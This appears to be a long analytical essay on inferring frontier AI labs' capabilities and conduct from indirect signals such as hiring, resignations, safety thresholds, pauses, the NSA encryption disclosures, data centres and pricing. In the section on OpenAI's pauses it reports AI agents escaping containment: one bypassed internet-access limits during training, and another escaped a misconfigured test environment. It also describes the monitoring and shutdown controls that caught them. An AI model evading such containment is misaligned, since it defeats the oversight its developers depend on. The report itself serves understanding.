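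Pay figures can also mislead when much of the pay is in shares. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's personnel cost more than $100,000 per person per month. According to EconoTimes, the company's share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while its cash pay rose by only $510 million. The recorded cost of share-based pay rises with the value of the shares, so part of the $100,000 reflects investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic rather than how badly the company needed the staff.

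### Orders for training data

Labs also pay for human work indirectly, through firms such as Mercor and Scale AI that recruit people to write and grade the examples models learn from. Like job advertisements, the kinds of workers recruited can reveal a lab's plans. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers to help teach its AI to build financial models. This was good evidence that OpenAI wanted to automate junior bankers' work and thought its AI still needed people to teach it how.

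Some observers would look instead for a fall in labs' orders for expert work. If a model could set itself tasks, grade its own attempts and learn from the results, its developer would need far fewer experts. Less specialised work has already been cut. In autumn 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed many of its generalist annotators and recruited specialists, while contractors at Mercor reported a pay cut of about 35% for generalists. The simplest explanation is that AI had become good enough to produce or grade the easier material. It would be more surprising if several labs cut their orders for expert work at the same time, from unconnected suppliers.

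A fall in labs' orders for expert-written data could have several explanations. The labs might be running out of money. AI-written data might have become good enough even in expert subjects, which would be real progress but far short of a model that trains itself. Or the labs might have found that expert data didn't help as much as they had hoped.

A lab might also have changed suppliers. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved work away from the firm, presumably to keep a rival's partner from seeing what they were training. An observer who watched only Scale AI would have seen demand fall for a reason unrelated to models.

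Other evidence can rule out some of these explanations. A lab short of money would probably cut its spending on compute too, and one that had changed suppliers would be ordering more elsewhere. It is harder to distinguish a lab that no longer needs expert data from one that never found it useful. An observer would have to wait to see how well the lab's next models did in the experts' subjects.

### How many departures are normal?

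People leave large companies all the time. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its new employees for at least two years and OpenAI kept 67%. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. At 18%, a company of 4,500 people would lose about 800 a year, or nearly 70 a month.

Reporters cover only the best-known of these people, whose departures can still cluster by chance. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers whose departure would make the news, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. There is a 13% chance that three or more leave in any one month, and about an 80% chance that this happens at least once in a year. An observer should therefore expect a headline about an exodus even if nothing unusual is happening at the lab.

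Departures aren't independent of each other, and many of the links between them have nothing to do with AI. Employees often receive their shares in stages, which is called vesting, and wait for the next vesting date before they leave. At a fast-growing company, many people reach those dates at about the same time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months. If the usual one-year wait for the first shares applies to them, departures could rise in 2027 just because more employees will have received shares.

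Share sales have a similar effect. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell shares worth $5 billion to $6 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. When the company went public in November, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave.

If staff leave a lab, observers could look at who they are to judge whether money or alarm about a model is the more likely reason. Kedrosky points out that people who joined early may have gained much more from their shares than recent recruits, so departures prompted by that money should mostly be of early employees, from every department. Alarm about a model should mostly lead people to leave the teams that test and train it, regardless of when they joined.

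Offers from rivals are another common cause of departures. Noam Shazeer may have moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI because he thought OpenAI had better models, or because it offered him more money, more compute or a more interesting job. An unexplained departure has so many possible causes that its likelihood ratio for any claim about a model is close to 1.

### Resignations with reasons

Some people do explain why they left, and a few have risked a lot of money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $1.7 million. OpenAI abandoned the policy after reporters revealed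 it in May.

Someone who merely disliked the job could have signed and kept the money, so Kokotajlo's refusal was strong evidence that he meant what he said. The policy also helps explain why others said nothing. Until OpenAI dropped it, employees with serious concerns would often have left as quietly as those with none.

Some of the best-documented resignations since then are:

| Person | Job | Reason given | Other things to consider |
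|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI | Safety had come second to "shiny products", and the team lacked compute | Joined Anthropic within two weeks |
| Steven Adler, announced January 2025 | Safety researcher at OpenAI | Fear about the pace of AI development at all the labs | Had been there four years |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led a safeguards team at Anthropic | Difficulty of letting values govern actions, in a world facing several crises | Wanted to study poetry |
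| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Explained the decision in a newspaper essay |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, March 2026 | Led robotics hardware at OpenAI | Too little deliberation before a deal with the Pentagon | Many outsiders had criticised the same deal |

Leike probably gave up something by leaving, but a rival hired him almost at once, so the financial cost is harder to judge than Kokotajlo's. But his complaint about compute was specific, and OpenAI could have rebutted it with figures. The company had publicly promised his team 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023.

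These explanations are mainly about how a company divides its compute, makes money or chooses its customers, and none describes a secret ability. Adler was worried about the technology itself, but his concern was the whole industry's direction rather than a particular model. Kokotajlo expected AGI soon, but he had published forecasts of rapid progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so his view was not simply a response to something he saw there.

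Resignations are more useful as evidence of a lab's conduct than of its capabilities, because outsiders have few other ways to judge conduct. Buck and Anders say in *How useful is the information you get* that it is hard to assess from outside how trustworthy a lab's people are and how they would react to signs of danger, even though this isn't really secret. They also report that inside information has moderately changed some lab employees' views about the risk from AI but has not changed others' views much. An employee who leaves in alarm may therefore know little about the danger that outsiders don't.

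### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Outsiders badly misread one departure. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it (Fortune, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was one of the board members behind the decision. The day before the dismissal, Altman had told a conference that he had been in the room for a major advance in the previous couple of weeks.

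On 22 November Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The article also described Q*, a project that some people at OpenAI believed might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources called it one item on a longer list of complaints. A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

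Many people believed the breakthrough was the real reason anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen asked what Sutskever had seen, and Musk replied, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam", according to Fortune (2023).

There was already evidence against the theory that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because Ilya Sutskever had seen something terrifying. The day after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Within three days of the dismissal, Sutskever himself signed a letter calling for Altman's return, which would have been strange if he had just been terrified by something under Altman's control.

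More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the same letter. Their signatures were weaker evidence that nothing alarming had happened, because most of them probably knew little about Q*. They also had money at stake, since the dismissal had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt.

Later accounts agree that Altman was dismissed for other reasons. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's investigation, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a board member who voted to dismiss him, testified in a 2026 trial that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo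 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In an earlier deposition, he said he had considered the dismissal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

Board members had left for various reasons, and their departures gave Altman's critics a majority, which explains the timing without Q*. All these witnesses had reputations to protect, and Altman disputes that he was dishonest. But the people who dismissed him had good reason to mention a frightening discovery, since it would have made their decision look much better. The fact that they didn't mention one is strong evidence that no such discovery caused the dismissal.

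Q* was real and new, although the rumours were wrong about what it had to do with Altman. OpenAI developed the work into o1, the reasoning model it previewed in September 2024. Buck and Anders count the months in between as a period when the company kept an important advance secret.

People found the theory more convincing once they heard that Q* existed, but this should have changed their minds very little. Suppose an observer initially gave a 10% chance that a breakthrough had caused the dismissal. There would certainly be a promising project for reporters to find if it had, and very probably (say, with probability 0.8) even if it hadn't, because a leading lab nearly always has some exciting research under way. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the estimate rises only to 12%.

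The best clue to Q*'s importance came from the technical part of the story rather than the boardroom. Reuters reported that the model could solve some mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren when given vast computing resources. The result was unremarkable, because GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard test of school mathematics that March. But the mention of computing resources might have interested a careful reader. OpenAI later showed that o1 got better at hard problems when it had more computing time.

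## What do tighter security and pauses reveal?

A lab that tightens its security or stops a training run often doesn't say why. The step is easier to interpret if the lab has a threshold policy, a published rule that requires specific safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Because the lab announced the trigger in advance, outsiders have fewer explanations to consider when it acts.

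Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold for helping people make biological weapons. A lab that adds safeguards only when its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold might add them with probability 0.9 if the model has crossed it and 0.05 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 18, so news of the safeguards raises the estimate to 82%. A lab without such a rule might add the same safeguards to please a large customer, so the news would raise the estimate much less.

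New safeguards are weaker evidence that a model has crossed the threshold if the lab also adds them as a precaution whenever it can't rule that out. Such a lab might add safeguards with probability 0.95 if the model has crossed and 0.4 if it hasn't, so seeing them raises the estimate only to 37%. Precaution is still sensible, since a lab that waits for proof may act too late. It also makes inaction slightly more reassuring, because the estimate falls to 2% if the precautionary lab adds no safeguards, compared with almost 3% for the stricter lab.

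Vague thresholds can also lead labs to treat identical models differently. OpenAI's "High" level for biology depends on whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Suppose tests show that a model raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous step from 10% to 18%. Two labs could sincerely disagree about whether that counts as meaningful help.

Labs also amend their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a missing safeguard might now be a response to a rival's release. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anyone comparing a lab's decisions over several years has to check which version of the policy applied to each.

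The law can also trigger new safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, depends partly on legal thresholds for computing power. A safeguard that OpenAI adds because of these thresholds shows that a model is large but doesn't reveal what any test of its abilities found.

### "Not yet determined"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its ASL-3 standard. The standard adds filters meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also adds more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.

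Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy required them if a model had reached the threshold or if the company hadn't established that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. It said it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model.

Anthropic had decided that its previous best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. An observer could therefore conclude that the company's tests no longer comfortably ruled out the need for ASL-3 with Opus 4, but not that Opus 4 would enable a novice to build a weapon.

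The timing of the security work is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing while Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. An outsider who noticed the preparations would have learned only about Anthropic's forecast, not about any existing model. Anthropic also said that acting early let it practise before the protections were necessary, which is a reason to act even if Opus 4 was harmless.

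At the same time, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, under the older ASL-2 standard. This makes the decision about Opus 4 more informative, because the company was evidently distinguishing between models. It is also fairly good evidence that Sonnet 4 was well below the threshold, because a precautionary lab would probably have applied the stricter standard to a model that was close to it.

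OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company decided to treat the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of "High" and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". That wording does not rule out weaker evidence, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that the agent did appear riskier than earlier models on certain tests.

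The label showed only that OpenAI could no longer confidently rule out that the model could meaningfully assist novices. OpenAI said it had not established that the model could do this, but some of the press treated the label as a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.

The label then became routine. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5 a few weeks later. In *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item on the company's cybersecurity plans, Coulton (2025) reported that by December 2025 it was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026 OpenAI was treating both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which was released with it, as High in biology and in cybersecurity. Outsiders could learn something from the first use of the label because earlier models had launched without it. If a lab gives every new model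 the same label, the likelihood ratio is 1, and outsiders would learn something only when a model didn't get it.

### Secrets kept from the staff

Labs also hide their work from their own employees. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had limited how many staff could see sensitive algorithms and new products. While the company was developing o1, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project. OpenAI had also moved some technology onto offline computers and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms.

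The secrecy around o1 hid an important advance, but a lab may guard every promising project this closely. If one in five restricted projects leads to a major advance, news of another restricted project implies only a 20% chance that it will lead to one.

The newspaper reported that OpenAI had sped up its security measures after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI accused it of building partly by distillation. But keeping employees away from each other's projects does little to prevent distillation, which requires only the answers that any customer can get. DeepSeek's success may have made OpenAI more worried about Chinese rivals in general, or given it a convenient reason for changes it already wanted.

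It helps to look at what a lab restricts:

| Main worry | Where the new restrictions should fall |
|---|---|
| Protecting a capability leap | One project, with a sudden change in who may discuss it |
| Espionage | Weights, buildings and data centres, and background checks on staff |
| Copying by rivals | What customers can see of the model's reasoning, and how many answers they can collect |
| Leaks to reporters | Product plans and launch dates, perhaps followed by dismissals |

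Concern about espionage best explains the fingerprint scanners and offline computers. The limits on discussing o1 could reflect either a leap in capabilities or a fear of leaks, and an outsider in early 2024 would have struggled to tell which.

Internal secrecy also makes the absence of leaks less reassuring, because fewer people know enough about a project to leak it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. In July it restored limited internal access to a model designed for long tasks, which it had withdrawn because of safety failures that earlier tests had missed. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the same model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Its mathematical ability was therefore already public, and outside observers learned only about its behavior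 from the pause.

The August pause is harder to interpret because OpenAI gave two reasons for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face hack and, separately, preliminary evidence that a coming model called Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of the framework defined that threshold, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new procedures require staff to pause a training run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Some later pauses may therefore reflect only an unresolved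 alert.

We can match some of the new safeguards to one reason or the other. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. Since the public could already use Sol, this rule is no evidence of a leap. It looks like a response to the hack, which had exposed gaps in the company's monitoring. Other rules applied only to Astra. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it monitored the model whenever it used tools. That is decent evidence that Astra had done well on hacking tests, although it is another case of a lab not ruling something out. We can infer little from it about how good Astra was at anything else.

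Either reason could have led to the training pause. A lab with leaky test environments would need to stop and repair them even if its next model were only slightly better than the last.

A pause depends on the gap between what a model can do and what the lab's safeguards can handle. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If both companies had equally capable models, the one with weaker safeguards would have paused. Outsiders who took OpenAI's pause as a sign that it was ahead ignored the possibility that its safeguards were weaker.

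Both companies were also preparing to sell shares. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a series of incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and American lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company under these pressures might announce a pause partly to look responsible. But OpenAI said that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and that stronger security had delayed its research. A pause meant only for publicity would have used less computing power and delayed research less, though outsiders can't check the 20% figure.

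In September, an AI agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached an outside service. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

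This is good evidence that one layer of containment failed and that the monitoring worked. It is also evidence about the agent's tendencies, since OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of behaviour. It is poor evidence of a general leap in capability, because how often models escape depends heavily on how well people contain them. The same newspaper mentions that Claude Opus 4.7, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, also escaped from a test environment because someone had misconfigured the environment.

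The breadth of a pause also doesn't measure how serious its cause was. OpenAI stopped almost all work on its best models after the milder incident in September, probably because it had become less tolerant of such failures over the summer.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI later described a system in which frontier training has no internet connection and staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's return to training once it had better safeguards counts somewhat against the commercial explanation for the summer's slowdown, which is that safety was a cover for cutting back. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew whether training had returned to full scale.

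### The encryption discoveries

In December 2026 the government's behaviour became a second source of evidence about the labs. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The next day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request.

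Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not mention a pause.

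A pause requested by a government is weak evidence of what a lab believes. Both companies endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, so they probably would not have stopped on their own. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that Google had told the government of faster progress than expected, but "to a lesser extent" than the other two. Yet *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, said Google's research had effectively stopped in November. If both accounts are right, outsiders cannot infer how much a lab had found from how much of its research it stopped.

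The request is better evidence of what the NSA believed. But the NSA breaks codes and once almost certainly put a back door into a public standard, so it would want early access to such research whether the findings were large or small. Reuters' sources said the agency was considering a rule that would let it see any significant result first.

How much the government's warning adds to the labs' own account depends on whether officials checked the mathematics. According to the NSA's release, quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the companies had come forward with the discoveries. So although the government spoke publicly three days before the two labs did, its information had come from them. Suppose the labs' word alone would leave an observer 60% confident that the weaknesses were serious. If officials checked the mathematics, they might issue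 their warning with probability 0.9 if the weaknesses were serious and 0.1 if they weren't, which would raise the observer's confidence to 93%. If they mostly passed on what they had heard, the probability of a warning about weaknesses that weren't serious might be 0.75, and confidence would rise only to 64%.

The first case is probably closer to the truth. The NSA employs many mathematicians, and VandeHei reports that it issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, so it wasn't simply following their timetable. Rushing changes to classified networks is also expensive. But the agency had long wanted those changes because of quantum computers, and it may have used the discoveries to press for them.

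Separate discoveries by two rival companies are stronger evidence than a claim by one, although the two described their findings in a single text after consulting officials on what to disclose. They also said they would move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The move is costly, and outsiders can check part of it because anyone connecting to a website can see which encryption it uses.

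The statement by NIST, the standards body, is probably not a third confirmation, though people could easily mistake it for one. NIST (2026) had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had published papers on the mathematics behind those standards on 30 November, and the joint statement says that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to them. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST appears to have been judging the published papers. Its assessment helps show whether the new encryption is safe, but not how badly the old encryption is damaged.

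Outsiders tried to work that out from limited evidence. Filippo Valsorda, who had reproduced the result on the NSA's curve seeds, inferred from the methods flagged in the agency's guidance that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. His guess is reasonable, but the agency might have flagged the same curves while enforcing an old rule, because the guidance told operators to remove methods that the government had never approved for those systems. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people. VandeHei wrote that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These accounts may all come from the same few briefings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it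 seems.

The silence of academic cryptographers adds very little evidence about how serious a weakness is. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they talk, so they would keep quiet about a modest weakness as well as a devastating one.

On 5 December the public still did not know:

- which algorithms the weaknesses affected
- how much computing an attack would take, and whether it needed a quantum computer
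- whether the two companies had found the same weaknesses, and when
- whether the NSA had already known about them
- exactly what the NSA had asked for, and which labs had complied

Reports over the next three days addressed only the last of these, and they disagreed. Reuters' two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had. Soghoian wrote that the NSA had "already shut down" the research. This is a stronger claim than a pause on request, but it cites Reuters and so isn't a second source for the pause. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA pushed back on 8 December. The agency could truthfully say that it wasn't slowing AI in general even if it had asked three companies to stop one kind of research.

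## What do spending, prices and products reveal?

A lab can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, though it can keep its reason for a pause secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes sites that cost tens of billions of dollars. A data centre is a good example of what Jervis called an index, because a lab would find it very expensive to fake one.

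### Estimating computing power from above

Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts get from such images to an estimate of computing power:

1. They count the cooling units and fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove.
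2. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity gives a rough figure for the power that the computers use.
3. They divide that power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying three months earlier.
4. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, and express the result as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

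Outsiders can use local permits to check estimates of a site's peak power demand. Diesel backup generators pollute, so companies usually need an air-quality permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest sites it is increasingly likely to be lower.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building draws, from sources that included direct reports and its own models of the cooling and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147, or about 1,180 megawatts for all eight buildings. Some of that goes to cooling and other overheads, so Epoch would normally divide by 1.4 for a site like this, which leaves about 840 megawatts for the computers. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*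 gave a similar figure of 824 megawatts in November 2026, along with computing power equal to about 1.02 million H100s and a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site listed at 824 megawatts, the range is about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. The error for Abilene is probably smaller, because it has six sources and few sites have that many. Errors at other sites could be larger. When Epoch mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model's predictions have otherwise fallen between 77% and 118% of known values, but Epoch tuned the model on those same values, so it may be less accurate for new sites.

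It is also hard to tell how much of a site is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, while the newsletter copy of the report put it at 0.3. Both projected 1.2 gigawatts for the finished site.

Adding up one lab's total computing power is harder still. Epoch's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Labs also rent from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, often on secret terms, so Epoch sometimes doesn't know who is using a data centre it has measured well.

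### What the chips could do and what they did

If OpenAI used the whole Abilene data center for a single 90-day training run and got 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the run would use about 6 × 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). This is only a rough upper limit, because OpenAI could train for longer or use several sites. The data center's size doesn't imply a minimum, because OpenAI might use the chips to answer customers' questions during those 90 days instead.

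Even the compute that a lab actually used is a poor guide to how good the model is. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside a capability score that combines many tests:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
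| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4 apparently used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored no better. Epoch marks both compute figures as speculative, and their scores are within each other's margins of error. The comparison between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 is more reliable. Kimi K2.5 used less than a third of GPT-4's compute and scored far higher, because developers had spent almost three years learning to get more out of each operation.

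Knowing a lab's computing capacity is therefore most useful for ruling things out, such as a very large model that the lab lacks the chips to train. Even a lab with plenty of chips may have trained a mediocre model.

### Whose money is at risk?

A large investment shows that the investor expects a return, but the investor isn't always the lab. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, so the $31.2 billion is partly evidence that Oracle is confident OpenAI will keep paying.

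Anthropic has taken on more of the risk itself. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven computing deals worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, or $441 billion. A week later, an amended filing listed $895.4 billion in compute commitments and $17.0 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, $441 billion is about six and a half years of revenue. Anthropic's leaders must expect revenue to grow a lot, or investors to keep giving them money. They needn't expect AI that surpasses people, since a steadily improving coding tool might be enough to fill the data centres.

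Outsiders can infer more about Anthropic's present needs from the $5 billion of short-term compute in Rijo's title. This spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic would have had little reason to spend this much unless it needed the chips immediately, though outsiders can't tell how much of the need came from customers and how much from researchers.

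Fear of falling behind can also justify a large investment. A lab that thinks a huge data centre has only a 40% chance of mattering should still spend $30 billion on one if not having it when it matters would cost $100 billion.

Borrowing further reduces how confident a lab needs to be before it builds. Suppose a data centre costs 100, and returns 150 if demand appears and nothing if it doesn't. A lab that uses its own money should build only if it thinks the chance of success is above 67%. Now suppose it puts in 20 and borrows 80, with 88 to repay only if the project succeeds. It gains 42 if the project succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, so building makes sense at any chance above 32%. The loan is better evidence of what the lender thinks, because the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, unless it can recover something by selling the chips.

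Circular deals, like Nvidia's with OpenAI, weaken the signal in a similar way. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic's equity, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Amazon could therefore be funding as much as a quarter of Anthropic's promised spending. The promise still costs Anthropic something, because it gives up shares and has to find the rest of the money. But Amazon gets much of its investment back as sales, so it might have agreed to the deal even if it thought Anthropic's models were ordinary.

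OpenAI, too, buys from one of its major shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which showed $34 billion in costs. Close to half of that went to the shareholder, Microsoft.

### How large is Mythos?

Outsiders also estimate a model's size from its speed and price. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters in use from memory. Suppose a group of chips can read 25 trillion bytes a second and each parameter takes up one byte. A model that uses 1.6 trillion parameters for every token can write at most 16 tokens a second for one user, while a model that uses 200 billion can write up to 125.

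Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used a more detailed version of this reasoning to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's size, though the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

Hardware and model design complicate the calculation. Newer chips read memory faster, and labs can produce several tokens at once. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so their speed is weak evidence of their total size.

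Price is even less reliable because it includes the lab's profit margin. If a model costs $4 per million tokens to run, the lab could charge $5 for a margin of 20% or $25 for a margin of 84%. It could also charge $2 and take a loss to attract customers.

Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as Anthropic's previous best model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd treats this as some evidence that the model was also about five times larger. That inference looks weak because the model's successor cost 60% less. The successor may have been smaller, but Anthropic may also have had more chips or accepted a lower margin.

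Competition also seems to affect prices. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for earlier versions of both. Two companies are unlikely to have had identical running costs twice, so they were probably matching each other's prices.

Another approach is to estimate how much compute the lab used to train the model. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, did this for Mythos, starting from an Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses:

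| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the site in November 2025 | About 500,000 | Public information |
| Most the site could do in a month | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | The chips' published speed |
| Length of the training run | 3 months | Guess |
| Share of the site used for training | One third | Guess |
| Share of maximum speed achieved | About 30% | Guess |
| Training compute | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | The last four figures multiplied together |

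It is also a guess that Anthropic trained Mythos at this site. Greenblatt first put the figure at 10^27 FLOP, then halved it "after further thinking". A commenter got 1.3 × 10^27, mainly by assuming that Anthropic used about 300,000 chips instead of 170,000 and got 40% of their maximum speed instead of 30%. The two estimates differ because of these guesses, not because either person had better information about Mythos.

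The uncertainty is even larger than that difference suggests. If the run could have lasted two to five months, used between a fifth and two-thirds of the site, and achieved 25% to 45% of maximum speed, the answer could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^26 to 2.6 × 10^27, a fifteenfold range, though the extremes are unlikely.

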